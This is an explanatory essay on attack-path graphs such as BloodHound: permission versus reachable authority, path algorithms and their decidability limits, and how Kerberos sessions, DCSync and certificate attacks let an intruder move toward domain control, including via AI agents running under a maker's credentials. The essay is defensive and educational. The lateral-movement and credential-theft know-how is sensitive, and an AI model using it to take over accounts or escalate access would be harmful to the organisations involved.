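# Attack-path graphs and the authority an identity can reach

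## What a graph of permissions adds to a list of them

An attack-path graph shows how an attacker could use control of one part of a computer network to take over another. Its points are an organisation's accounts, groups and machines, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first could gain control of the second. Security teams use these graphs to look for chains of takeovers that end at something valuable. BloodHound, first released in 2016, draws them for Windows networks. Its developers at SpecterOps have since extended it to cloud services and, in 2026, to AI agents.

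An invented example shows why such a map is useful. Omar works on a company's help desk. His account cannot open the payroll file because the file's access list includes Ines but not him. He does have administrator rights on workstation W12, because repairing it is part of his job, and Ines logged in to W12 this morning. Windows keeps a logged-in user's credentials in memory to prove the user's identity to other machines, and an administrator can often extract them. With Ines's credentials, Omar can read the payroll file, and so can anyone who has broken into his account.

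An essay that Microsoft posted in April 2015, *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, rests on nearly the same case. Bob manages a domain controller (the server that checks logins for a Windows network) from his workstation. Every other administrator of that workstation can take over Bob and, through him, the domain controller. Those administrators log in to other machines in the course of a normal week, so an intruder on any of those machines has a way in too. The essay then traces a larger example, which begins at a single server with hundreds of users. Two of them administer workstations, and an administrator of the company's most valuable machine has logged in to each. That makes two separate routes to the valuable machine, each four takeovers long, and it follows that the machine is no safer than the least protected thing on either route. (The essay's reading list opens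 with Heat-ray, an earlier paper on the same snowballing takeovers.)

### Permission and authority

A *principal* is an identity to which an administrator can grant permissions, such as a user, group, machine or program's account. A *permission* is an action that the access-control system lets a principal perform directly. A *credential* is a password, key, ticket or token that lets its holder act as a principal. A principal's *reachable authority* is everything it could bring about, directly or by taking control of other principals and resources. Omar has no permission to read the payroll file, but reading it is within his reachable authority.

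*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper by Miller and Shapiro on access control in operating systems and programming languages, distinguished permission from authority before BloodHound existed. Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a system file and Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. That authority results from both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour in passing the text on.

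Miller and Shapiro show how far permission and authority can differ by comparing two ordinary ways to copy a file on Unix. In the first, the user gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, and since it might receive any name, it needs access to every file the user can open. In the second, the user's shell opens the two files and passes only those to the program, already open. The result is the same, but in the second case the program could do its job with access to only those two files. Under the often-cited "principle of least privilege", each program should have no more privilege than its task requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that it is unclear whether this means least permission or least authority.

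Authority is harder to establish than permission because it depends on behaviour. One can look up whether Bob has permission to read the file today, but whether he will ever get the text depends on what Alice and everyone else between him and the file choose to do, which nobody can predict in general. Miller and Shapiro argue that one can still compute a conservative bound by considering only the arrangement of permissions, assuming that every program will pass on whatever it can, and checking whether any chain connects Bob to the file. If there is no chain, one can reliably conclude that Bob cannot get the text. A chain shows only that he might, and knowledge of how particular programs behave can rule out some of these cases. Whether even this bound is computable depends on the system's rules for changing permissions. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues,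 2016) later formally defined these notions, with separate bounds for current and eventual authority.

An attack-path graph computes something close to this bound. Alice helps Bob voluntarily, whereas Omar needs no help from Ines once he holds her credentials, because he then decides what her account does and her intentions no longer matter. The graph usually leaves out what Ines might do willingly. If she would e-mail the payroll file to anyone who asked, Omar has authority over its contents by Miller and Shapiro's definition, but the usual attack-path graph has no arrow for it. This omission is perhaps tolerable for human employees, but it is more serious for software whose whole purpose is to act on request.

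### Why reviewing permissions one at a time fails

Omar's route to the payroll file depends on three facts: he administers W12, Ines has a session there, and Ines may read the file. One reviewer checks the file's access list and another checks the list of W12's administrators. Each rightly approves the entry they see, because Ines needs to read the file for her work and Omar needs to administer W12 for his. Removing any one of the three facts would cut the route, so no single one is the mistake. Neither review would have shown the session, because it is not a permission.

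The same thing happens with AI agents. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes an employee who is allowed to use an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making such agents. A colleague, whom Microsoft calls the agent's maker, set it up to connect to other systems with the maker's own credentials, which give access to sensitive cloud resources. Each setting is reasonable by itself, but together they let an employee with no rights to those resources reach them by asking the agent. The employee has not taken control of anyone, because the agent has Alice's role in Miller and Shapiro's example by design and acts under the maker's identity.

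SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) attributes such combinations to several valid configurations, often managed by different teams, which makes them harder to notice. Shamir argues that a configuration review generally cannot connect the facts across Microsoft's products or follow the change of identity at each step. Both pages come from a company that sells an alternative to such reviews, and Shamir's claim is a little strong. A patient reviewer with access to all the settings could trace the employee's route by hand, since it has only two or three steps, but would have to know which chain to trace. A network with thousands of accounts has far too many possible chains to check by hand, and each new login or group membership can complete one.

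Most of the facts in a graph already appear in some list of permissions. The graph adds a judgement about what each fact lets a principal take over, and a way to follow those judgements from one principal to the next. It can also hold facts that no permission list contains, such as who is logged in where.

### What an edge means

In a graph, the points are called *nodes* and the arrows are called *directed edges*. A *path* is a sequence of edges, each starting at the node where the previous one ended. The *reachable set* of a node is that node plus every node that a path from it leads to.

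*Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) compares two ways of recording a town. A register that pairs each resident with an address is accurate but useless for planning a route. A map with addresses as nodes and streets as edges records how the addresses connect, so a reader can find routes even between places that share no street. Robbins, who co-created BloodHound, applies this distinction to any proposed design. If the design never connects nodes that are more than one step apart, a graph is the wrong tool and an ordinary database would do.

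Paths in the graph are meaningful only if every edge means the same thing. A *traversable edge* from A to B means that whoever controls A can take control of B without any permission that A does not provide. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, a page of BloodHound's documentation, also requires that the attacker gain enough control of B to use the edges that lead out of B. For example, a help-desk group that may reset Bob's password without knowing the old one has a traversable edge to Bob, because a member of the group can set a new password, log in as Bob, and go on to whatever Bob can take over.

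"Control" is a slightly loose word for what an edge represents. BloodHound draws an edge from each user to the groups the user belongs to, though an ordinary member cannot rename a group or expel anyone from it. The edge is there because members hold all the group's permissions, which is enough for the path to continue. SpecterOps' *About BloodHound Edges* describes edges as pointing in the direction of attack or privilege. An arrow from group to member would record membership just as accurately, but it would be worthless for finding paths, as Robbins notes, because belonging to a group gives the group no power over the member.

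Some permissions give control only in combination. A Windows domain has two rights to request changes from the directory that don't give control separately, but a principal with both can obtain the password data of the whole domain. BloodHound records the two rights as non-traversable edges, which its path search ignores, and adds a traversable edge when a principal has both. The added edge is a *composite edge*, meaning one that is drawn only when several conditions all hold.

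Every edge is therefore a prediction about how a system will respond, and the edge from W12 to Ines is one of the less certain ones. SpecterOps' *HasSession*, the documentation for that edge, says that a session makes it possible, but not certain, that usable credentials are on the machine. Microsoft's guidance on remote administration adds that whether they are there depends mainly on how the person logged in. Logging in at the machine's own console leaves reusable credentials there.

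### Taking control and reading data

Ines can read the payroll file, but a list of salaries does not let her act as anyone else, so no path continues from it. That is why the file has not yet appeared as a node. Reading data and gaining control are different outcomes, and a graph that treats them as the same will show takeovers that cannot happen.

The reachable set R(s) of a principal s uses only traversable edges, and P(v) is everything that a principal v may do directly. The reachable authority of s is the union of P(v) over all principals v in R(s). R(Omar) contains Omar, W12 and Ines. The payroll file enters when the union is taken, through P(Ines).

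Whether the right to read data deserves a traversable edge depends on what the data contains. If the payroll file also held a database administrator's password, anyone who could read the file could take control of that administrator's account, so the right to read it would merit one. SpecterOps' list of traversable edges includes several of this kind, such as the right to read the password that Windows manages for a machine's local administrator and the right to fetch secrets from a cloud key store.

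Access that sounds powerful may not count as an attack path. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAccess* classifies an access token's reach into a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, as scope of access instead. SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable* does not count even the right to create or edit scripts in Jamf, a system for managing company computers, as control, because an edited script does nothing until a policy runs it.

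Data access still matters. Salaries, medical records and source code may be what an intruder wants, so they belong at the end of a path in the graph.

### The systems on the map

*Active Directory* is Microsoft's directory for Windows networks. It stores an organisation's users, groups and computers, and the rules for who may change each of them. A *domain* is a collection of these that is administered together. Entra ID is Microsoft's counterpart for cloud services. *Kubernetes* runs many packaged programs across a cluster of machines. *SaaS* (software as a service) refers to applications that a vendor runs and customers use over the internet.

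A *cloud role* is harder to define, because providers use the word differently. In Entra ID, a role is a bundle of permissions, and Robbins describes its assignment as a triple of the principal who receives the role, the role itself, and the scope of objects it applies to. In AWS, Amazon's cloud, a role is itself a principal. It has no permanent password, and other principals can assume it for a limited time if its settings allow them to. A *service account* is an account for a program instead of a person. Because programs run unattended, their credentials are often stored on the machines that run them.

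*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes *AI agents* as systems that can make decisions and take actions toward complex goals with limited human supervision (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In the designs it considers, an agent receives instructions, gathers more information from other sources, processes the result (typically with a large language model, and often over several rounds), and may then act. A *tool* is a function the agent uses to act, such as a database query or a call to another company's service. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an *MCP server* is a program that uses it to offer tools or information to an AI application. The MCP documentation specifies that each tool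 has a name and a machine-readable description, and that the model itself can choose which tools to invoke and when.

That last feature makes granting permissions awkward. Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other questions, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. The project has since published a summary of the replies, but its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

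Miller and Shapiro's conservative bound starts from the arrangement of permissions, assumes the worst about behaviour instead of predicting it, and returns a "no" or a "maybe" on whether an identity can reach a given authority. Two questions remain. The first is how far to trust a "no" from the graphs that BloodHound and similar tools build, since somebody had to choose which edges to draw. The second is whether the same analysis still works when some of the nodes are agents, which act for people who do not control them and choose their next step from what they have just read.

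## How the reachable set is computed, and when it can be

Finding everything that Omar can reach takes one pass through the graph, provided that each edge works independently of the others. Suppose that his network has three more nodes: the groups Sync and Migration, and the Windows domain itself. Ines belongs to both groups. Sync copies staff records out of the directory, and Migration is left over from an old project, but its members still administer W12. Each group has one of two rights over the domain, and an identity needs both rights to control it.

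*Breadth-first search* keeps a list of the nodes it has found and a queue of the nodes whose outgoing edges it hasn't examined yet. Omar starts in both.

| Node taken from the queue | Traversable edges lead to | Newly found |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | W12 | W12 |
| W12 | Ines | Ines |
| Ines | Sync, Migration | Sync, Migration |
| Sync | nothing | nothing |
| Migration | W12 | nothing, since W12 is already on the list |

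The queue is now empty, so Omar's reachable set has five nodes, and the domain is not among them. The list of found nodes keeps the search from looping forever through W12, Ines and Migration. If the search also records which node led to each new one, it can print a path with the fewest takeovers, though that path may not be the easiest to carry out.

Each node enters the queue at most once, and the search examines each edge at most once. The running time for V nodes and E edges is therefore O(V+E), meaning it grows at most in proportion to their sum. A network of 100,000 nodes and a million edges needs about 1.1 million steps. Repeating the search from every node could take 110 billion steps, but finding only which nodes can reach the domain takes one search from the domain with all the edges reversed.

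### Rights that work only together

The search missed the domain, which Ines can take over. Sync has the right that BloodHound calls GetChanges, and Migration has GetChangesAll. Domain controllers regularly copy changes from one another. According to SpecterOps' *DCSync*, a principal with both rights can request such a copy, including any principal's password hash (the form in which Windows stores a password).

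No choice of simple edges represents this correctly. If both rights were traversable, every member of Sync would seem to control the domain, and the graph would contain *false paths*, which nobody could follow in the real system. If neither were traversable, the graph would have a *missing edge*, meaning that it would omit a real way to take control. The graph needs a rule with two conditions, which draws a traversable edge from a principal to a domain if the principal has both GetChanges and GetChangesAll over that domain. A second rule gives each group's rights to its members.

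The computation applies these rules to the known facts until nothing new appears. In the first round, Ines gets GetChanges through Sync and GetChangesAll through Migration. In the second, she has both rights, so the computation adds BloodHound's DCSync edge from her to the domain. A third round adds nothing. Breadth-first search on the enlarged graph then finds a path of three takeovers from Omar to the domain.

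BloodHound derives the extra edges in a stage called *post-processing*, after loading the collected data and before looking for attack paths. SpecterOps' *Analysis Process* lists 35 types of edge that this stage creates. One right can contribute to several of them. For example, SpecterOps notes that GetChanges also combines with a third right, GetChangesInFilteredSet, to create an edge called SyncLAPSPassword.

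Some rules have many more than two conditions. Windows networks can run a service that issues digital certificates, which users can log in with instead of passwords. A badly configured certificate template lets a user request a certificate in someone else's name, an attack known as ESC1. Robbins starts from the six conditions given in the white paper that first described the attack, including that no manager has to approve the request and that the requester may choose the name on the certificate. He adds three more that the attack needs, such as that the domain accepts logins with certificates from this issuer. Post-processing creates some of the edges that his rule tests for, so one derived edge may depend on others.

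The attack lets its user impersonate anyone, which could mean an edge to every account. Robbins instead draws one edge to the domain, because an edge to every user could add millions to the database. That hides the reasons for the edge, so BloodHound has a panel that displays the nodes and edges behind it. An administrator needs this detail to repair anything, since nobody can delete a DCSync edge directly. One has to take away GetChanges or GetChangesAll. (It also complicates the search for a minimum cut, the smallest set of edges whose removal separates two nodes, because one permission may support many composite edges.)

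Deriving the composite edges once and then searching for paths is a shortcut that can miss some paths. Suppose that Ines belonged to neither group but had permission to add members to both. She could add herself to each and gain both rights. Those memberships are not in the snapshot (the configuration, collected at one time, from which the tool builds its graph), so a rule based only on existing memberships would draw no DCSync edge from her. The ESC1 query that Robbins gives for teaching purposes has this gap because it follows only existing memberships, though he warns that it is not BloodHound's production logic. Adding a rule that treats anyone who can add members to a group as a member of it would close the gap.

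A composite edge also has one starting node. That suits DCSync, where a single principal must have both rights, but not a payment that two different managers must approve. An attacker who controlled both managers could approve the payment, but neither manager alone has an edge to it, and no sequence of edges can represent the combination. Rules can handle this case if their conditions can refer to everything the attacker controls so far.

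### Nothing gained is ever lost

Applying rules until nothing new appears gives the right answer only if the attacker keeps everything gained in earlier steps. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) made this assumption explicit and called it *monotonicity*. Under this assumption, no step an attacker takes destroys the conditions for another, so the attacker never has to undo steps or worry about their order.

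Without monotonicity, an analysis has to consider every combination of things the attacker might hold at once. For 40 things, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Earlier attack-graph tools had this problem because they used *model checkers*, programs that explore a system's possible states. With monotonicity, the analysis tracks a single set, which can grow at most 40 times.

One efficient method keeps a count of each rule's unmet conditions. When a new fact appears, the program lowers the count for every rule that has that fact as a condition, and when a count reaches zero, it adds the rule's conclusion as a new fact. The program handles each condition once, so its running time is proportional to the total length of the rules. If a rule refers to "any principal" or "any group", the program first has to make a copy of it for each combination of actual names. For a fixed set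 of original rules, the number of copies grows only polynomially with the number of names.

The monotonicity assumption is often false. Restarting W12 would remove Ines's credentials from its memory. Resetting a user's password to take over the account makes the old password useless, even to an attacker who was relying on it elsewhere, and the user may notice and call for help. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that methods based on monotonicity cannot represent some real situations, and proposes a technique meant to be more expressive than those methods and to scale better than model checkers.

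For a defender, though, the resulting errors are mostly on the safer side. If the rules cover every step of an attack that would really work, the computed set contains everything the attack achieves. Each step needs only what the attacker had at the start or gained from earlier steps, so the rules can derive its result. The set may also contain results that no attacker could obtain together, because getting one would prevent getting another.

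This argument fails for rules that require something to be absent. ESC1 works only if the template does not require a manager's approval. If approval is required today, the rule adds no edge, but an attacker with permission to edit the template could switch the requirement off and then use ESC1. The remedy is to restate the removal as an ability, "can switch off approval", and write a rule for it. BloodHound has a separate edge, ADCSESC4, for principals who can edit a template this way.

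### The same computation in Datalog

Datalog is a small logic language for writing such rules. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, used it to build a network security analyser of that name. Omar's case needs only a few lines, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
holds(P, R, D) :- granted(P, R, D).
holds(P, R, D) :- member(P, G), holds(G, R, D).
edge(P, D)     :- holds(P, getChanges, D), holds(P, getChangesAll, D).
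edge(P, G)     :- member(P, G).
controls(Y)    :- controls(X), edge(X, Y).
```

The collected configuration supplies facts such as member(ines, sync), and controls(omar) marks the starting point. A Datalog engine then derives every "controls" fact that follows from these facts and the rules. The last rule replaces the breadth-first search, so post-processing and path-finding don't need to be separate steps.

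MulVAL's rules mostly concern software flaws. A typical rule concludes that an attacker can run code on a machine with a program's privileges if the program has a remotely exploitable flaw and accepts network connections, and the attacker can connect to it. That conclusion may then satisfy the conditions of other rules. Ou and colleagues report that the analysis takes seconds for networks with thousands of machines, once it has the data. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a violation of the security policy, which the administrators then addressed. This result is useful, but it does not show how many attack paths the rules missed.

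Plain Datalog always finishes because its rules cannot create new names. Omar's example has eight names, six for nodes and two for rights. The three places in "holds" can be filled in only 8³, or 512, ways, so the engine eventually runs out of facts to add. If rules can create new principals, the engine is no longer guaranteed to finish.

### Why there is no general algorithm

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems whose rules can do that in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model records permissions in a table, the *access matrix*, with a row for each subject (an active party, such as a running program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Subjects are also objects, so they have columns too. Commands change the system. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if so, performs a fixed list of operations, which can add or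 delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it before.

An owner can usually grant rights at will, so whether another subject can gain a right is often trivially true. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the owner and other trusted subjects from the access matrix before checking. An attack-path graph keeps its administrators because an attacker might take over any of them.

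They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. The proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of instructions. The construction runs as follows:

- A chain of subjects, each of which owns the next, represents the tape.
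- The symbol in a tape cell becomes a right that the corresponding subject has over itself. Another such right marks the machine's current position and state.
- Each instruction becomes a command. It checks for the right combination of state and symbol, replaces the symbol, and moves the state marker to the neighbouring subject.
- When the machine moves past the end of the chain, a command creates a new subject there.

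The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine ever reaches its final state, and it is known that no algorithm can do this. If a protection system simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other, then no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix of even that one system.

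The result does not rule out an answer for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. They admit that these are unrealistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two. Tripunitara and Li later showed, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, that the proof of how hard this special case is wrongly assumes that such systems are monotonic.

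Forbidding creation makes the safety question decidable for every system in the model. Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems probably need exponential time in the worst case. Forbidding deletion instead, known as the monotonic case, leaves the question undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, which cite a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo.

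### What the take-grant model gives up

In the *take-grant model*, the safety question can be answered in linear time even though principals can create other principals without limit. Jones, Lipton and Snyder developed the model in response to the undecidability result, and Lipton and Snyder published the linear-time algorithm in 1977. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the model's four rules. A subject with the "take" right over a node may copy any right that the node has. A subject with the "grant" right over a node may give that node any right the subject has. A subject may also create a node with any rights over it, or remove its own rights over a node.

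In a graph made up only of subjects, Bob can obtain the right to read a file if someone already has that right and a chain of take and grant edges connects Bob to that person, whichever way the edges point. Breadth-first search can check this in O(V+E) time by ignoring edge directions. When the graph also contains objects, which cannot apply rules themselves, the conditions on the chain are more complicated, but the check still takes linear time.

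Direction doesn't matter because subjects who cooperate can pass rights either way along an edge. Suppose that Alice can read the file and may take rights from Bob, while Bob has no rights over Alice. Bob creates a new node, with take and grant rights over it. Alice takes the grant right from Bob and uses it to give the new node her right to read the file. Bob then takes that right from the new node. This requires everyone to cooperate, so the answer is an upper bound on what could happen. For cases without full cooperation, Snyder defines theft, in which nobody who already has the right may grant it to others, and counts how many subjects have to take part in a transfer. An attack-path graph must keep its directions for a similar reason, since control of W12 need not lead back to Omar even though control of Omar leads to control of W12.

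The reachable set can be computed here even though subjects can create unlimited nodes, because the rules only copy existing rights. Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, argue that each subject needs to create only one node, since it can give itself every right over that node and a second would add nothing. All the rights that could arise therefore fit in a graph with at most about twice as many nodes as the original. Removing rights doesn't prevent the computation either, because no rule requires a right to be absent and every removal can wait until the end. Frank and Bishop's method for computing the whole set takes O(V⁴) time, much longer than checking whether one particular right can arise.

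| What the rules allow | Deciding whether a principal can get a right |
|---|---|
| Adding rights among existing principals | Polynomial time for any fixed set of rules |
| Adding and deleting rights among existing principals | PSPACE-complete in general |
| Creating principals and adding rights | Undecidable in general |
| Creating principals under the take-grant rules | Linear time |

A snapshot with a fixed set of rules that never remove anything belongs in the top row of the table, so the undecidability result does not prevent BloodHound from computing the reachable set. The snapshot has finitely many nodes and kinds of edge, so the computation must end. An attacker in the real network is not limited to the snapshot's contents, and can create accounts, write new policies and assign roles after it is taken.

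Many of these changes need no new node. If someone may add members to a group, an edge from them to the group covers every use of that permission. If someone may start a new machine in AWS and attach an existing role to it, the graph can include a composite edge from them to the role, whether or not the machine exists yet. Frank and Bishop's argument suggests adding one stand-in node for each creator where new principals get only what their creators already have or could obtain.

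Computing the reachable set is harder when a new principal can receive rights that its creator could not otherwise get. For example, a script might assign roles to new accounts according to their labels, and one of those roles might let its holder create accounts with other labels. Such a script checks conditions, creates a principal and gives it different rights, and the Turing machine construction requires little more than that. Real scripts of this kind are usually simple enough to analyse individually, and so would be an agent that may start other agents only from a short list of approved types. But the analyst has to write a rule for each of them. Without that rule, a finding that no path exists applies only to principals that existed when the tool took the snapshot.

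## Logged-in sessions and stolen credentials as edges

A snapshot also records who was logged in where, and Omar's route to the payroll file depended on one such record. W12 opens files and sends e-mail for Ines without asking for her password each time, so it must hold credentials that other machines accept as hers. Whoever controls W12 can use those credentials to act as Ines, even though she never gave anyone permission to do so. BloodHound represents this with a *session edge*, which runs from a machine to a user whose credentials are exposed there because the user is logged in.

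### What a login leaves on the machine

Windows domains rely mainly on Kerberos to check identities. The protocol's standard is *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman et al., 2005). A trusted service called the *key distribution centre* (KDC) runs on the domain controllers and shares a secret key with every user and every server. A user's key comes from the user's password. When Ines logs in and later opens the payroll file, the machines do the following:

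1. W12 asks the KDC for a *ticket-granting ticket* (TGT). The KDC invents a temporary session key and puts one copy inside the TGT, which it encrypts so that only the KDC can read it. It encrypts another copy with Ines's own key and sends both to W12.
2. W12 uses Ines's password to decrypt its copy of the session key. It keeps this key and the TGT in memory, and Kerberos no longer needs the password.
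3. When Ines opens the file, W12 sends the KDC the TGT, the name of the file server, and a timestamp that it has encrypted with the session key. The timestamp proves that the sender holds the key.
4. The KDC replies with a *service ticket*, which it has encrypted with the file server's key, and a new session key for use with that server.
5. W12 presents the service ticket to the file server with a fresh encrypted timestamp. The server decrypts the ticket and finds Ines's name inside.

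Microsoft's *Ticket-Granting Tickets* explains why the TGT exists. Without it, W12 would have to prompt Ines for her password every time she used a new server, or store the long-lived key derived from that password. The TGT lets W12 store a key that is good only for one login session.

An intruder who copies the TGT and its session key from W12's memory can repeat the last three steps for any server that Ines may use. A stolen service ticket works only on the server it was made for, since no other server has the key to decrypt it. *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, makes the same distinction. The TGT justifies an edge to Ines in an attack-path graph because it lets the thief act as her across the domain. A service ticket for the payroll server does not, because it only lets the thief do what Ines may do on that server.

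An eavesdropper could copy both kinds of ticket from the network but couldn't use them without the session keys, which never cross the network unencrypted. The edge starts at W12 because that machine holds both the tickets and the keys. This weakness is almost as old as Kerberos. *Limitations of the Kerberos Protocol*, a summary of a 1990 paper by Bellovin and Merritt, notes that the designers had single-user workstations in mind, and that on a shared machine an attacker who is logged in at the same time can get at another user's stored keys.

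Besides tickets, memory can hold password hashes and, in some cases, the password itself, according to Microsoft. Windows accepts a hash in place of the password for some network logins, so a thief who has Ines's hash can keep using it after her session ends, until she changes her password.

Credential Guard, a Windows feature, moves TGTs and password hashes into a part of memory that the rest of the operating system cannot read. According to Microsoft, it does not protect service tickets, defeat keyloggers, or stop malware on the machine from using a logged-in user's privileges. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds in *Enable Credential Guard* that a privileged user can turn the feature off and collect hashes from later logins. The intruder may not need to copy anything. Windows attaches a token to each running program to mark whose authority it has, and SpecterOps notes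 that an administrator can start work under another logged-in user's token. Running Credential Guard is therefore not enough reason to delete a machine's session edge. The feature makes it harder to steal Ines's credentials and use them elsewhere, but does much less to stop someone from using her identity on W12 while she is logged in.

### From a workstation to a domain administrator

BloodHound calls the session edge HasSession. When Ines is logged in to W12, the edge runs from W12 to Ines, because logging in gives Ines no control over the machine. The name suggests the opposite direction, since we would ordinarily say that Ines has a session on W12. The choice seems not to have been obvious to the tool's creators. In SpecterOps' *Episode 13* (2026), a podcast for BloodHound's tenth anniversary, they recall weeks of debate about the first few kinds of edge, including whether to reverse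 this one.

Two more kinds of edge are enough to make long paths. *MemberOf* runs from a principal to a group it belongs to, and *AdminTo* runs from a principal to a machine it administers. AdminTo counts as an edge because, according to BloodHound's older documentation, an administrator can run programs on the machine remotely, impersonate other users who are logged in there, and often disable security software that would interfere.

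Suppose that someone has taken GetChanges away from the group Sync, so Ines no longer has the DCSync edge to the domain. She also belongs to a third group, Payroll Operators, whose members administer a server called PAY1. This morning Dana, a domain administrator, connected to PAY1 by Remote Desktop to repair a failed update, and she is still logged in. An intruder who controls W12 can now follow this path:

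| From | Edge | To | What would remove the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| W12 | HasSession | Ines | Ines logs out |
| Ines | MemberOf | Payroll Operators | An administrator takes Ines out of the group |
| Payroll Operators | AdminTo | PAY1 | An administrator withdraws the group's rights on PAY1 |
| PAY1 | HasSession | Dana | Dana logs out |
| Dana | MemberOf | Domain Admins | An administrator takes Dana out of the group |

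The pattern can repeat for as long as the network supplies new sessions: a machine leads to a user, the user to a group, and the group to more machines. Domain Admins is a common place for the search to stop because its members can control every machine and account in the domain. BloodHound's creators say in the podcast that it was never the real target of the attacks they carried out for customers. It was a convenient stop on the way to whatever the customer most feared losing, such as a payroll system. (An intruder who wanted only Ines's payroll file could have stopped after the first edge.)

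Before Dana connected, the path ended at PAY1. Her login changed no permissions, but it extended the path to Domain Admins. If 300 of the company's accounts could reach PAY1 this morning, all 300 can now reach the whole domain. Microsoft's *Attractive Accounts for Credential Theft* calls logins like hers, by powerful accounts on insecure machines, the "core vulnerability" behind credential theft.

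Whether Dana left reusable credentials on PAY1 depends on how she connected. If she had opened a shared folder on PAY1 or used a remote management console, her own workstation would normally have kept the TGT and sent PAY1 only a service ticket for PAY1. Microsoft classes these as network logins, which leave no reusable credentials on the destination unless delegation (a setting that allows a server to act for its users elsewhere) is enabled. Ordinary Remote Desktop does leave reusable credentials on the destination, as do scheduled tasks and services that run under a user's account. For those tasks and services, Windows also saves the password on disk.

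Remote Desktop has a mode called RestrictedAdmin that would have avoided the problem. Microsoft's *Why You Should Use RDP RestrictedAdmin* explains that in this mode the destination receives only a service ticket or the answer to a one-time challenge. The drawback, according to BloodHound's older documentation, is that a server that allows the mode will also accept a Remote Desktop login from someone who has stolen a password hash but doesn't know the password. The mode therefore removes a session edge but makes a hash stolen elsewhere more useful.

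None of this protects the machine Dana is sitting at. Microsoft warns that remote administration always exposes credentials on the computer where the connection starts, and recommends a dedicated, hardened workstation for important accounts. A second account for privileged work does not replace that workstation. If Dana reads e-mail under an ordinary account and types her administrator password on the same machine, malware that arrived by e-mail can capture the credentials for both accounts. The graph would show session edges from her workstation to both accounts.

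### How BloodHound came about

Attackers once had little reason to follow chains of sessions. The creators of BloodHound worked as *red teamers*, whom organisations hire to attack them and report the results. In SpecterOps' podcast, they recall that the built-in administrator account used to have the same password on nearly every machine in a company, so taking over one machine usually meant taking over almost all of them. In a graph, 1,000 machines that share a password have an edge from each machine to every other, or 999,000 edges, and nobody needs software to find a path between them. One of the creators remembers thinking that his profession was finished when Microsoft released LAPS (Local Administrator Password Solution), which gives each machine a different password.

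Red teamers turned to sessions instead. They would take over a machine, see who was logged in, work out what else those people administered, and move on to the next machine. BloodHound's creators called this "derivative local admin". Heat-ray, an earlier research system, had computed such chains under the name "identity snowball attack". Finding a chain of eight or ten steps by hand took days or weeks. The abstract for *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, the 2016 DEF CON talk that presented BloodHound, adds that an attacker working this way sees the whole path only after finishing it and may have missed a shorter one.

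A friend told Robbins that the problem was elementary graph theory. Robbins then adapted a script that ran Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths. The script needed gigabytes of memory for a network of about a thousand machines, so the team turned to Neo4j, an existing graph database. Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August 2016. BloodHound's graph had three kinds of node (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of edge (MemberOf, AdminTo and HasSession).

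Robbins, in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, says that BloodHound found in seconds what used to take days or weeks. That covers only the search. Vazarkar, in the podcast, puts collecting the data first at about two hours, which is still a large saving. Attackers benefited immediately because Active Directory let any ordinary user read most of what the tool needed, so an intruder with one stolen account could draw nearly the same map as the administrators. Others soon automated the next stage, following the paths. *The Industrial Revolution Of Lateral Movement* (Beery, 2017) includes a timeline that lists GoFetch, an open-source tool that does this with BloodHound's paths. Its developers demonstrated an early version three months after BloodHound's release.

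Defenders could run the same search and remove what it found, though the creators say that many security teams at first refused to use a red-team tool. They also describe a customer that had been running BloodHound on its own network for several years before hiring them. They collected the data and searched for a path from ordinary users to Domain Admins. They found none because the customer had already fixed everything the graph could show, though the creators first suspected a bug in the software.

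The story comes from the company that sells BloodHound's commercial version and concerns one network, but it is believable because it embarrassed the people who tell it. The graph had no path made of the edges BloodHound could represent at the time, but other attacks may still have been possible, and the team went looking for them. Schroeder makes a related point about certificate services, which had been running in some networks for ten to twenty years before BloodHound could represent attacks on them. A network with no paths in one version of the tool could have some in the next without anyone changing a setting.

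### Reading, resetting or adding a credential

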